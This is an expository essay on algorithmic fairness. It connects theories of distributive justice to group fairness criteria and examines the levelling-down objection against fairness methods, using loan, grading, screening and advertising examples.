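Hertweck and colleagues argue that a theory of justice describes an ideal distribution among individuals, and that group criteria test whether deviations from this ideal fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The deviations arise because real systems make mistakes, so some people get less than they would under the ideal and others get more. Hertweck and colleagues present this as their own interpretation, since researchers have no agreed definition of algorithmic fairness.

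An evaluation therefore starts by choosing a theory of justice and checking whether the distribution among individuals satisfies it. If it does, the evaluation is finished. Otherwise, the evaluator measures how far the distribution is from the ideal and separately checks whether the deviations are biased against a group. Hertweck and colleagues call such bias "structural injustice", a term other philosophers use more broadly.

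This answer relies on distinguishing a pattern from a theory based on it. Someone can apply the egalitarian pattern to the error rates of two groups without accepting an egalitarian theory of justice, which usually requires individuals to be equal in some currency. Patterns and theories are easy to confuse because philosophers use the words "egalitarian", "sufficientarian" and "maximin" for both.

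Hertweck and colleagues also distinguish criteria from metrics. A criterion is a condition that a distribution either meets or fails, for example that all equally deserving people have the same utility. A metric measures how far a distribution is from meeting it. For equality, the metric could be the variance, the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes, or the gap between the highest and lowest utility. In the grading example, the choice of metric affects whether the class counts as nearly equal. The variance is small when group 2 is small, but the gap between the highest and lowest grade is one full grade even if group 2 has a single member.

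One can check whether a distribution achieves equality or sufficiency by looking at the actual distribution alone. Maximin requires a comparison with other feasible distributions, because a worst-off person's wage of €10 does not show whether a different policy would have raised it. Hertweck and colleagues call such theories "optimization-type" and include prioritarianism and utilitarianism among them. One can measure how well a distribution does under these theories, but one must know the alternatives to tell whether it meets their goal.

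### Why a sufficientarian might want equal rates

Hertweck and colleagues use an example from Frankfurt in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but only forty units exist. If everyone received an equal share of four units, all ten would die. A sufficientarian would give five units to eight people and let two die.

Now suppose the ten people belong to two groups of five. The same number survive whether both deaths are in one group or there is one in each, so counting how many people have enough doesn't distinguish the two cases. But if the person sharing out the food picked both victims from a group they despised, most people would see a further wrong. To detect it, a sufficientarian can compare the two groups' survival rates.

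Hertweck and colleagues propose this test for sufficientarian distributions, where U is a person's utility and t is the threshold:

$$P(U>t \mid G=A) = P(U>t \mid G=B)$$

The test ignores how far below the threshold a person falls. This is like a medicine that works only as a whole pill, so that someone with half a pill stays as sick as someone with none. The pattern is egalitarian because it requires the groups to have equal rates, but the underlying theory is sufficientarian.

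Sufficientarianism and a test that compares groups can lead to opposite conclusions. If 95% of a population has enough, a sufficientarian may be nearly satisfied, even though the other 5% make up the whole of one group. If only 1% of each group has enough, there is no bias between the groups, but almost everyone is in need.

Hertweck and colleagues show that simplifying the test to require that each group's average be above the threshold can reverse the right answer. Suppose the threshold is 5 units, below which people starve. In group 1, 95 people have 5.1 units and five people have 1. In group 2, 95 people have 4.9 units and five people have 9. The average is about 4.9 in group 1 and 5.1 in group 2, so group 2 passes with 95 people starving, while group 1 fails with only five. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) nevertheless uses group averages, allowing inequality between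 groups as long as each group's expected utility reaches a minimum.

### Two wage lists

For maximin, Hertweck and colleagues compare two lists of hourly wages. People whose names begin with A belong to group A, and those whose names begin with B belong to group B, which is marginalised.

| Hourly wage | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | Anna | Berta |
| €20 | Berta | Basti |
| €30 | Anton | Barbara |
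| €40 | Basti | Anna |
| €50 | Adriana | Anton |
| €60 | Barbara | Adriana |

The groups have roughly equal talent and motivation, and Hertweck and colleagues stipulate that the differences in pay come from unequal opportunities. The two lists are equally good under maximin because the lowest wage is €10 in both, and under leximin because the wages match at every position from lowest to highest. Hertweck and colleagues think that someone who accepts maximin and also cares about bias against groups should prefer the first list.

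They suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of people, because the single worst-off person always belongs to some group. One test asks whether members of each group are equally likely to be in that 5%. Another asks whether the worst-off 5% within each group are equally well off. With only six people, the first test is easier to apply to the bottom third, which contains one person from each group on the first list and two people from group B on the second. For the second test, the lowest wages within the groups are €10 and €20 on the first list, and €10 and €40 on the second. The two tests can disagree in a larger population. For example, each group might make up half of the worst-off 5%, while those from one group earn €1 and those from the other earn €9.

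Heidari and colleagues had instead applied maximin to group averages, which can leave out the people maximin is supposed to protect. If 95 members of group 1 have a utility of 100, five have a utility of 10, and everyone in group 2 has 60, then group 1 has the higher average. A rule that raises the average of the worse-off group would help group 2 rather than the five people who are worst off.

| Theory | Ideal among individuals | One measure of distance from the ideal | Test for bias between groups |
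|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | Equally deserving people have the same utility | Variance of utility | Groups have the same average utility |
| Sufficientarianism | Everyone is above the threshold | Share of people above it | The same share of each group is above it |
| Maximin | The worst-off person is as well off as possible | Average utility of the worst-off 5% | Groups are equally likely to be in the worst-off 5%, or the worst-off 5% of each group are equally well off |

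A policy can raise the lowest wages while worsening the result of the test for group bias. Hertweck and colleagues treat this trade-off as a moral question. They mention that Rawls settled it by putting fair equality of opportunity ahead of the difference principle.

### What counts as a shortfall?

The bank example from the earlier sections shows how much this proposal leaves open. Suppose the ideal distribution gives loans to everyone who would repay and no one else. The bank would then approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, but it actually approves 60 and 30.

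Demographic parity counts the whole gap of 30 percentage points as bias, though the ideal itself includes a gap of 20 points. The criterion of equal true positive rates covers only refused repayers, who are 20% of the repayers in group A and 40% in group B. Counting all wrong decisions gives 24 in group A and 22 in group B, which makes group A look slightly worse off. The ideal therefore gives a reason to reject demographic parity here, but it does not determine which criterion should replace it. That also depends on whether a loan to someone who will default is a deviation that matters, and whether it can make up for refusing someone else in the same group.

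The same difficulty affects their test for egalitarian distributions, which compares average utility. Suppose the teacher marks group 2 erratically, giving five of its ten students an A and the other five a C. The generous and harsh grades cancel out, so the group's average is still a B and the test detects no bias, even though every wrong grade is in group 2.

### Which groups, and why groups at all?

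The wage lists are troubling because Hertweck and colleagues stipulate that group B is marginalised. If A and B were just people's initials, few people would care. Their proposal does not explain which groups to compare. Some restriction is necessary, because Cangiotti and Loi showed that hardly any imperfect procedure gives equal chances across every irrelevant trait.

One possible restriction comes from constitutional law. In *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, Young discusses the legal scholar Owen Fiss, who held that the American guarantee of equal protection is about the status of groups, and that someone who challenges a practice needs to show how it harms a group's status. This would explain why race matters and initials do not, but the explanation is closer to relational egalitarianism than to sufficiency or maximin. It also requires an account of what a social group is. *Young,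 Gilbert, and Social Groups* criticises Young's categories as arbitrary and inconsistent, and prefers the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of how people form a "we".

Comparing broad groups can also hide unfairness to people who belong to more than one of them, which Binns discusses as "fairness gerrymandering". For example, a bank might have 50 creditworthy applicants in each of four categories: black women, black men, white women and white men. If it approved all the black men and white women and refused everyone else, its approval rate would be 50% for each race and each sex, even though it refused every black woman. Checking every combination of traits would reveal this, but ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations. With 10,000 applicants, each combination would contain about ten people on average, so few that even random decisions could look biased.

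Hertweck and colleagues accept that one can also look for this kind of bias among individuals, but they use groups because patterns are easier to find there. Groups may be unnecessary where a lottery is possible. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a version of maximin, proposed by David García-Soriano and Francesco Bonchi, that applies to each individual's chance of a good outcome. A lottery meets it if nobody's chance could rise without reducing the chance of someone who is no better off. If there were food for eight of ten people, such a lottery would give each person an 80% chance of surviving, whatever their group.

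A prediction system seldom works like a lottery, so a particular applicant's chance of a loan is usually either 0 or 1. Castro (2022), in *Representative Individuals and Fair Machine Learning*, started from the common demand that someone's chance of an erroneous judgement should not depend on their race or gender. *The Representative Individuals Approach to Fair Machine Learning* interprets this kind of demand by treating group rates as the chances of a hypothetical person who represents a social role. On this view, we owe it to each actual person that their representative has an appropriate chance.

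This view makes the group comparison part of what justice requires, whereas Hertweck and colleagues use it to check how a system falls short. But the view offers little to a creditworthy applicant whom the bank was certain to refuse. Each applicant also belongs to many groups, so someone still has to decide which group's representative counts.

### Does the test for bias assume equality?

Hertweck and colleagues suggest that maximin's concern for the worst off is itself a reason to prefer the first wage list. This is doubtful, because both lists leave someone on €10 an hour, and sharing a group with the person on €20 does not make Berta any poorer. The preference for the first list therefore needs another reason, which they provide by describing a supporter of maximin who also cares about structural injustice.

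The extra premise could be that groups should bear equal shares of misfortune, which is an egalitarian principle about groups, or that nobody should be disadvantaged because of their group. Someone can hold this second, anti-discrimination principle without valuing equal shares for their own sake, and would then treat unequal rates as evidence of wrongdoing. The examples fit the anti-discrimination principle well, because the teacher is stipulated to be biased and the wage differences come from unequal opportunities.

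The two principles differ when chance produces the gap. If a fair lottery decided which two of the ten people went without food, both would come from the same group 44% of the time. The groups' survival rates would then be 100% and 60%, but nobody would have gone without food because of their group.

Hertweck and colleagues do not settle on one reading. They define structural injustice as an unfair distribution of deviations among groups, which suggests that the distribution is itself the wrong. They also write that a difference in averages "hints at possible structural injustices", which treats the difference as evidence of injustice. The evidential reading is easier to defend, and it explains how a sufficientarian can use an equal-rates test without becoming an egalitarian about shares. The sufficientarian still needs some principle of equal treatment from outside sufficientarianism. Hertweck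 and colleagues add that one could instead require every group to reach a minimum rate, so the test need not be egalitarian even between groups.

### Calibration is a poor fit

Suppose the ideal score is 1 for everyone who would repay and 0 for everyone who would default. Calibration then requires the errors to average zero among people with the same score in each group. But the errors that cancel out belong to different people. In the earlier example, everyone in group A has a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B has a score of 0.4. People who would repay therefore get scores that are 0.4 too low in group A and 0.6 too low in group B, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

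The strict form of calibration can be tested within a single group. In a town where everyone belongs to the same group, one could still check whether 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides accounts of algorithmic fairness into comparative and non-comparative ones, and a test of whether deviations fall more heavily on one group than another is clearly comparative. The looser form of calibration also compares groups, but it compares people with the same score rather than the shortfalls of people who deserve the same treatment.

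Predictive parity is similarly limited because it leaves out everyone the bank wrongly refused. Hertweck and colleagues' account therefore works better for demographic parity and equalised odds, each combined with a suitable ideal, than for calibration or predictive parity.

### The same principle at two levels

Computer scientists draw a similar contrast between individuals and groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. If an employer adjusts a hiring model so that more women get interviews, a man who doesn't get one may complain that a woman with nearly the same qualifications did. Many researchers look for technical compromises between the two kinds of measure, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews such methods.

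Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. Individual fairness seems to express consistency, or treating like cases alike, and group fairness seems to express egalitarianism. But consistency gives no guidance until someone decides which cases are alike, and egalitarian reasons can guide that decision. If two applicants have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, an admissions panel might regard that applicant as better qualified.

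In his main example, a college finds that group A has lower scores than group B on the SAT entrance test. If the college believes that discrimination lowers group A's scores by about 100 points, it can treat a 1500 in group A as similar to a 1600 in group B, or it can use demographic parity. If it believes that the gap comes from personal choices, it can compare the raw scores or require calibration.

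| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity of raw scores | Calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity of scores adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

In Binns's view, a panel that cannot decide between raw scores and demographic parity is therefore undecided about why the gap exists. He also denies that individual fairness treats people as unique individuals, because it still generalises from recorded features and works like a comparison of very small groups. German lawyers call justice in the particular case *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, and it may require facts that no model has recorded. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) also regards individual and group fairness as complementary, and gives each its own measure.

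Binns shows that one moral view can motivate both individual and group fairness measures, but a system that satisfies one may still fail the other. For example, applicants with identical records can receive calibrated scores of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, which violates the raw individual measure that Binns pairs with calibration. This supports Hertweck and colleagues' advice to check individuals and groups separately.

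### Evidence that one person can point to

In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025), Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues took up the 2024 proposal and tried to measure group bias while still accounting for individuals. They argue that it should always be possible to prove a violation of individual fairness by pointing to how a small set of people were treated, whoever else is in the data. For example, a rejected university applicant could point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. Violations of demographic parity can't be proved this way, because adding or removing one person can change whether the criterion is met. A person can't show that their own refusal was unfair just by pointing to their group's low approval rate.

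Their solution is to count how often each group's members fare worse in such comparisons. This requires knowing which person in each pair fared worse. A violation of Dwork and colleagues' criterion means only that two similar people got different results, so a pair with one person from each group would add equally to both groups' counts.

The method handles the earlier examples well. When the clerk tosses a coin, half the repayers in each group can point to a similar person who got a loan, so many individuals are treated unfairly but there is no bias between groups. When the teacher gives everyone in group 2 a C, every student in that group has a complaint and nobody in group 1 does.

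The erratic teacher is a harder case. Five students in group 2 have a C, but all 90 students in group 1 can cite the five undeserved As as evidence of mistreatment. If we count everyone who has some evidence, the teacher has mistreated 100% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. Ben-David and colleagues offer another measure, based on the chance that a randomly drawn person supplies the evidence. That chance is 5% for a student in group 1 and averages 47.5% in group 2, so this measure is a better guide to where the teacher went wrong. Both measures require knowing who is similar to whom, which is the old difficulty with individual fairness. Ben-David and colleagues also acknowledge that not every individual measure corresponds to a theory of distributive justice.

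### Injustice outside the data

A more basic objection is that statistics about a system's decisions miss the injustice that matters most. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that most fairness metrics concern only the local distribution of goods such as loans or accurate predictions. Although Hardt and colleagues cited no theory of justice, she classes them with those who formalise Rawls.

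Her example is Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company has driven up the cost of housing. Mandy's landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. She applies for a bank loan. The company's software now allocates these loans, and the company's ethicists have made it comply with an equality of opportunity metric. Mandy gets the maximum loan and the company boasts about social justice. But she still can't afford the rents, and she will probably end up deep in debt.

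Kasirzadeh relies on Young's broader concept of structural injustice, in which social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or opportunities. These processes can result from many people pursuing their own interests within accepted rules, so there may be no single culprit. Young therefore thought that people's responsibility for helping to change the structure depended on their power, privilege, interests and ability to organise. Kasirzadeh argues that companies that design algorithmic systems carry much of this responsibility, and that choosing a fairness metric does not fulfil it.

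Hertweck and colleagues agree that satisfying a statistical criterion does not prove that a system is just. They use "structural injustice" only for what a decision system's data can reveal, so their proposal does not cover Mandy's situation.

Kasirzadeh's objection is stronger against a bank's error rates than against statistics in general. Figures on evictions, rents and borrowers' debts two years later would show much of what is wrong in Mandy's city. One could also apply the method of Hertweck and colleagues to the whole housing market, comparing how far different groups fall short of an ideal in which everyone has adequate housing. But comparing rates would not show who has the power to change the rules. The same rents could result from the company's conduct or from a shortage of land, and Mandy would have a complaint against the company only if its conduct were a cause.

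Researchers have since extended the idea of shortfalls to goods other than loans and jobs. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, apply it to injustices that people suffer as knowers, such as when prejudice makes others believe them less than they should. They write I\* for the ideal condition and I for the actual one, and measure the deficit as

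$$\Delta_I = |I^* - I|$$

If a speaker is right 80% of the time but a platform treats her as right 60% of the time, her deficit is 0.2. The formula gives the same result if the platform overrates someone by the same amount, so it does not show the direction of the error, which Ben-David and colleagues require. Quaresmini and colleagues leave excess credibility to future work. They also accept that their measures do not fully capture the wrong of disbelieving someone out of prejudice, which lies partly in the relation between speaker and hearer.

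## Does equalising groups make people worse off?

Most group criteria concern the gap between two rates, which can be closed by raising the lower rate or lowering the higher one. The bank from the earlier sections approves 80% of the people in group A who would repay and 60% of those in group B. It could equalise these true positive rates in several ways.

| What the bank does | True positive rate in both groups | Effect on group A | Effect on group B |
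|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 12 more repayers in group A | 60% | 12 repayers lose loans | None |
| Moves six loans from group A to group B | 72% | About five repayers and one defaulter lose loans | About five repayers and one defaulter gain loans |
| Approves ten more people in group B | 80% | None | Eight repayers and two defaulters gain loans |

The criterion of equal true positive rates doesn't distinguish between these policies. Refusing 12 more repayers in group A helps no one in group B, so it is levelling down. Moving six loans also leaves group A worse off, but other people get the loans. Someone who loses a loan that way may have a complaint, but can't say that the loss helped no one. Approving ten more people takes nothing from any applicant, though the bank has to find people in group B who are as likely to repay as those it already approves.

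### Parfit's objection

Parfit named the levelling-down objection and aimed it at telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, anything that removes an inequality must be good in at least one way, even a disaster that ruins the better off and helps nobody. Suppose a software fault deletes the approvals of 12 repayers in group A. Someone who thinks the gap between the groups is bad in itself would have to regard the fault as good in one way.

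Parfit imagined that everyone is born a twin, that one twin in each pair is blind, and that surgeons transplant one eye from the sighted twin to the other. He was inclined to think this policy justified, because the blind twin gains so much. Blinding the sighted twin without a transplant would make the two just as equal, but he found it hard to believe that this would improve anything.

Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value people's welfare as well as equality. They can answer the charge that they would blind people by saying that the loss of sight far outweighs the gain in equality. The weighing can be difficult in less extreme cases. Parfit compared a world where everyone has a welfare level of 150 with one where half the people are at 200 and half are at some lower level N. He thought pluralists might struggle to rank the two when N was between about 120 and 150, and that they had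 no principled way to fix the weights.

But Parfit's objection is that egalitarians see something good in levelling down, even if they would not recommend it. Parfit (2012) returned to this point and rejected the suggestion that a moral theory need only give plausible verdicts all things considered. A theory that reaches the right verdict can still be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome.

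Deontic egalitarians, who object to unjust treatment rather than to inequality itself, avoid the levelling-down objection. They can say that the worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. Parfit thought this position had a drawback. If a gust of wind scatters resources that we were about to share equally, nobody has acted unjustly, so a deontic egalitarian may have no reason to share them out again.

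### Temkin's reply

The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts the implication that Parfit finds absurd. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair that some are worse off than others through no fault of their own. He does not think anyone should blind the sighted, because equality "is not all that matters".

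Temkin traces the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, which says that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He argues that few people accept it once they see what it implies. Suppose decent citizens have good lives and vicious thugs have poor ones. If everyone's life became great, everyone would gain, yet Temkin thinks the new situation would be worse in terms of justice, because the thugs would fare much better than they deserve. He also cites Parfit's own non-identity problem, in which a policy that changes which people are born can make the future worse without being worse for anybody who lives in it.

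Prioritarians also have trouble relying on the Slogan. Because they give extra weight to the worse off, they think that one change can improve the world more than another even when nobody gains more from it. Temkin takes this argument from the philosopher Ingmar Persson and concludes that avoiding the levelling-down objection is a poor reason to give up equality for priority.

Temkin mentions a less defiant reply in a note but does not pursue it. A conditional egalitarian holds that equality has value only in some circumstances. It might have value when the worse off gain from it, for example, but not when everyone is blind.

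Temkin shows that the objection needs an argument, since merely insisting that levelling down is in no way good would beg the question. But his reply gives little help to a bank that levels down, because he cares about undeserved inequality between people. Of the 100 applicants who would repay, 72 get loans under the bank's original policy. If the bank refuses 12 more in group A, only 60 get loans, which makes these equally creditworthy people more unequal. Counting a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance among them rises from 0.20 to 0.24. It falls to 0.16 if the bank instead approves ten more people in group B. (When fewer than half get the good, further refusals reduce the variance.) So an egalitarian who compares individuals has no reason to welcome the 12 refusals even in one respect. Only someone who values equality between groups has to answer Parfit's objection here.

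### "Strict egalitarianism by default"

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They write that most researchers define fairness as reducing the gaps between groups while preserving as much of the system's accuracy as possible. They argue that this often makes the better-off group, or even every group, worse off, and they call the underlying attitude "strict egalitarianism by default".

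Suppose a cancer screening tool detects 90 of every 100 cancers in one group of patients and 70 of every 100 in another. Developers could equalise the rates by letting the tool miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in the first group. Some of those patients would die without early treatment, and nobody in the second group would be diagnosed any sooner. Mittelstadt and colleagues also count relational harms, such as stigma and a loss of solidarity. A hospital that let the tool miss cancers it could detect, just to equalise the rates, would hardly be showing its patients equal concern.

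Levelling down can happen without anyone intending it. Fairness methods are usually designed to find the most accurate system that satisfies the criterion, and Mittelstadt and colleagues blame that goal for much of the levelling down. For example, suppose the bank must equalise true positive rates using only its original decisions and each applicant's group.

- To raise group B's rate to 80%, it has to approve half of the 70 people it refused there, chosen at random. On average, eight of them would repay and 27 would default, so the bank makes 19 more wrong decisions than before.
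- To lower group A's rate to 60%, it withdraws a quarter of its 60 approvals there at random. On average, 12 repayers and three defaulters lose their loans, so the bank makes nine more wrong decisions.

Levelling down is more accurate than levelling up. Combining them would not help, because each percentage point adds 0.45 wrong decisions in group A and 0.95 in group B.

With a detailed score, the result is usually less stark. Suppose the bank starts from the most accurate threshold in each group, where the last applicant it approves is about as likely to repay as to default. Tightening group A's threshold slightly barely reduces accuracy, whereas raising group B's rate to 80% means lending to people who will probably default. The most accurate common rate is therefore between 60% and 80%, so group A still loses, but group B gains something.

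The comparison depends heavily on treating all mistakes as equally bad. If refusing someone who would repay counts as more than one and a half times as bad as lending to someone who would default, approving people in group B at random is the better of the two policies, even with the bank's poor information. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is normally far worse than a false alarm, so a developer who maximises plain accuracy has chosen the wrong goal, regardless of any concern for equality.

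Mittelstadt and colleagues also tested two widely used fairness toolkits. They ran Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, on the Adult data, a set of American census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 on the German Credit data, which classifies 1,000 borrowers as good or bad risks. The caption for the second run names the Adult data, although the text says German Credit. They present the results as examples of levelling down, but give the rates only in charts. The runs are evidence that ordinary tools can lower a group's rate on ordinary data, but two runs are too few to show how often this happens or how much the other group usually gains.

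### Fairness methods on photographs

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), including Russell, give more detailed figures in an earlier paper, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. They tested fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They compared people the annotators had marked as male with everyone else, and averaged the results over 13 attributes. The table shows four of the seven existing methods they tested, each before and after the change to the standard classifier. "Higher" refers to whichever group had the better figure, and "lower" to whichever had the worse.

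| Method | Higher true positive rate | Lower true positive rate | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap between groups | 74% → 56% | 61% → 52% | 90.1% → 87.9% |
| FairMixup, which blends photos from the two groups | 81% → 48% | 73% → 44% | 91.4% → 86.4% |
| Extra weight for under-represented examples | 72% → 67% | 57% → 60% | 89.5% → 89.1% |
| Separate final layers for each group | 72% → 76% | 57% → 66% | 89.5% → 88.9% |

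The penalty and FairMixup shrank the gap in true positive rates to about four percentage points by greatly lowering both groups' rates. This goes further than the levelling down that Parfit described, in which the worse off lose nothing. All seven methods lowered the accuracy of the less accurately classified group, and six also lowered the other group's accuracy.

Zietlow and colleagues summarise their findings more broadly than these figures support. Extra weighting raised the lower true positive rate by about three points. Separate final layers raised it by nine and also raised the higher rate, so anyone who cares mainly about missed cases could call that levelling up. Whether a method levels down therefore depends on which rate is used to measure people's interests. The task in this experiment was detecting glasses, so the results made nobody better or worse off.

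Their explanation starts from a standard way of dividing a classifier's error into three parts. Noise (N) comes from inconsistent labels, bias (B) from a model too simple to fit the data, and variance (V) from fitting the particular training examples instead of the general pattern. The expected gap between the groups' error rates is

$$E_{\text{fair}} = |N_A + B_A + V_A - (N_B + B_B + V_B)|$$

A large neural network can fit its training photos almost perfectly, and each photo usually has only one label, so N and B are close to zero. The remaining gap is roughly |V_A − V_B|, which appears only on new photos. A method that equalises errors on the training photos therefore has almost nothing to equalise. It can still shrink the gap on new photos by making the network worse overall, because a classifier that guesses at random satisfies equalised odds perfectly. Zietlow and colleagues suspect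 that some methods do this by adding noise to the training.

The explanation doesn't apply to most lending, where simple models trained on a few columns of financial data make many errors on their training examples. For such models, Zietlow and colleagues accept the usual view that a fairness method can raise accuracy for one group by lowering it for another.

They also tried to help the worse-off group directly by generating new training photos that blend existing ones. This raised the lower accuracy from 90.1% to 90.4%, but it widened the gap in true positive rates from 12.5 to 14.3 points and slightly reduced the lower true positive rate. When people were divided into four groups, by gender and by whether they had the attribute, a version that concentrated on the weakest group did much better. It raised that group's accuracy from 62% to 68% on the full training set and nearly halved the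 gap in true positive rates between the genders. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so in this case some people did lose for the benefit of others.

Researchers often report only overall accuracy and the size of the gap, which can hide the difference between these outcomes. Suppose a tool is 90% accurate for one group and 80% for another of the same size. One fairness method changes the figures to 85% and 83%, and another to 80% and 78%. In both cases overall accuracy falls and the gap shrinks to two points, but only the first method helps the group that was worse off.

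### Levelling down in advertising

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) provides evidence from a working system. After a legal settlement with the US government, Meta introduced a system to make the audience that sees certain adverts, such as those for housing, more like the audience eligible to see them. According to the evaluation, Meta could satisfy the settlement's measures by showing the adverts to fewer people, because the measures do not prevent the total audience from shrinking.

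When the evaluators tested this with real adverts, Meta's system reduced the differences between groups that the settlement measures, but it also raised the cost to advertisers, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities. To see how that could level down, suppose an advertiser's budget buys 10,000 views, 6,000 by men and 4,000 by women. If equalising the audience makes each view a quarter more expensive, the budget buys only 8,000 views, or 4,000 for each group, which closes the gap without any more women seeing the advert.

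The case shows that prices, as well as the way a system classifies people, can cause levelling down. A regulator who looked only at the shares of men and women would miss it. The evaluation recommends that future advertising rules address the risk explicitly.

### Do users of the criteria believe in strict equality?

Whether a criterion permits levelling down, whether common methods cause it, and whether the people who use the criterion believe in strict equality are three separate questions. The first is a matter of logic. For example, a bank that refuses everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds. Calibration permits something similar, since giving each applicant their group's base rate as a score satisfies it but discards useful information about individuals.

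There is also good evidence that some common methods level down in practice. It is strongest for large image classifiers, and the advertising study adds a commercial example. But this evidence does not show that equalising rates always harms people. In the CelebA figures, some methods helped the worse-off group by one measure and hurt it by another. A bank can also close the gap by gathering better data on group B and so making fewer mistakes.

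The evidence about what users believe is much weaker. Hardt and colleagues, for instance, introduced equalised odds to detect discrimination. Even the methods are seldom strictly egalitarian. The penalty that Zietlow and colleagues tested works by minimising

$$\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{male}} - \bar{f}_{\text{other}})^2$$

The first term adds up the classifier's errors. The second squares the difference between the groups' average scores, among people who have the attribute, and λ sets the weight of that difference. This has the form of a pluralist view, since it gives weight to both accuracy and equality. Using it still lowered both groups' true positive rates by a wide margin. A developer can therefore level down without believing in strict equality, and a pluralist formula doesn't prevent this if the term balanced against equality is a poor stand-in for people's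 welfare.

Developers who require exact equality and then maximise accuracy come closer to strict egalitarianism, because they put equality before everything else. Yet a strict egalitarian would be indifferent between equal rates of 60% and 80%, whereas these developers would choose whichever was more accurate, although accuracy may be the wrong basis for the choice. The complaint is more plausible if "by default" means that researchers level down out of neglect rather than conviction. Mittelstadt and colleagues' finding that researchers in the field do not carry out the measurement and analysis needed to justify levelling down supports this version.

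The effects of levelling down can sometimes justify it. Temkin notes that the objection assumes that the worse off gain nothing, and this is not always true of loans. If shopkeepers from both groups compete for the same customers, refusing loans in group A may bring business to shopkeepers in group B. The bank could also be pushed to collect better data if the rule makes it lose good customers in group A until it serves group B equally well. A defender of the rule would need evidence that these benefits occur, and would have to explain why the 12 people who would have repaid should be refused loans to achieve them.

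### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" by design. Instead of requiring equal rates, a minimum rate constraint requires every group to reach some acceptable level. For true positive rates and a minimum r, the condition is

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=g) \geq r \quad \text{for every group } g$$

Lowering group A's rate never helps the bank meet this condition. If the minimum is 70%, group A already passes with 80%, and the bank must approve four more of group B's repayers. The groups may still end up ten points apart. The previous section used such a minimum to test for bias between groups, whereas here it guides the system's design.

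Developers can already apply the idea with *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit. One of its examples uses Fitzpatrick-17k, a collection of photographs of skin conditions on different skin tones. The user asks for the most accurate classifier that detects at least 70% of the positive cases in every group. A separate option forces levelling up for users who also want approximate equality. This option works because measures such as the true positive rate rise as a system selects more people.

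That fact is also the source of the harm. A bank can reach any minimum true positive rate by lending to everybody, and Zietlow and colleagues warn that such a measure is easy to game with a system that produces many false positives. With its existing information, the bank has to approve about 18 more people at random in group B to reach four more repayers, and about 14 of them default. The bank loses money, and the borrowers who default may damage their credit records. In screening, a higher minimum may mean biopsies for more healthy patients. A minimum true positive rate therefore needs a limit on false positives, but when a system predicts badly, there may be no setting that satisfies both.

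Raising one group's rate without lowering another's may also be impossible when the good is scarce. A bank with money for only 90 loans cannot approve ten more people in group B without refusing ten in group A. It can still reach a minimum of 70% by moving five or six loans between the groups, but it cannot reach a minimum above 72% unless it gets better at predicting who will repay.

Somebody also has to choose the minimum. In *OxonFair* the user types it into a line of code, so a programmer might decide how many missed diagnoses are acceptable. A lender would probably prefer a low minimum for loans, and a patient a high one for cancer detection. A regulator could choose instead, but would need to know how much each kind of error harms the people affected, which error rates do not measure.

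A minimum set too low also hides discrimination. The bank already satisfies a minimum of 60%, even if group B's lower rate results from past discrimination. Designers can adopt minimum rates as a rule and still measure the gaps between groups.

### Fairness without harm

Some recent work keeps equality as an aim but forbids any group to lose by it. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which covers image classifiers and models that combine images with language, uses the condition

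$$R_a(h) \leq R_a(h_0) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

R is the group's average loss from errors, h is the new system and h₀ is the original one. The benchmark adds this condition to the usual group criteria on the grounds that enforcing those criteria alone "inevitably harms model performance". "Inevitably" is too strong, since better data on group B could make the bank both fairer and more accurate. Still, the condition excludes the first policy in the bank's table, because group A would have 12 more errors.

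*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reaches a similar result by combining equality with a separate baseline for each group. If the baselines are the bank's current true positive rates, the bank must keep group A's rate at 80% or above, and equality then requires it to raise group B's rate to the same level.

Some evidence suggests that developers can meet such conditions on standard datasets. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a method that sorts people into groups and trains a model for each. The paper reports that on every dataset tested, each group did at least as well with its own model as with a single model for everyone, and no group would have done better with another group's model. It also reports that the gaps between groups were smaller than with rival methods that did equally well on those two tests.

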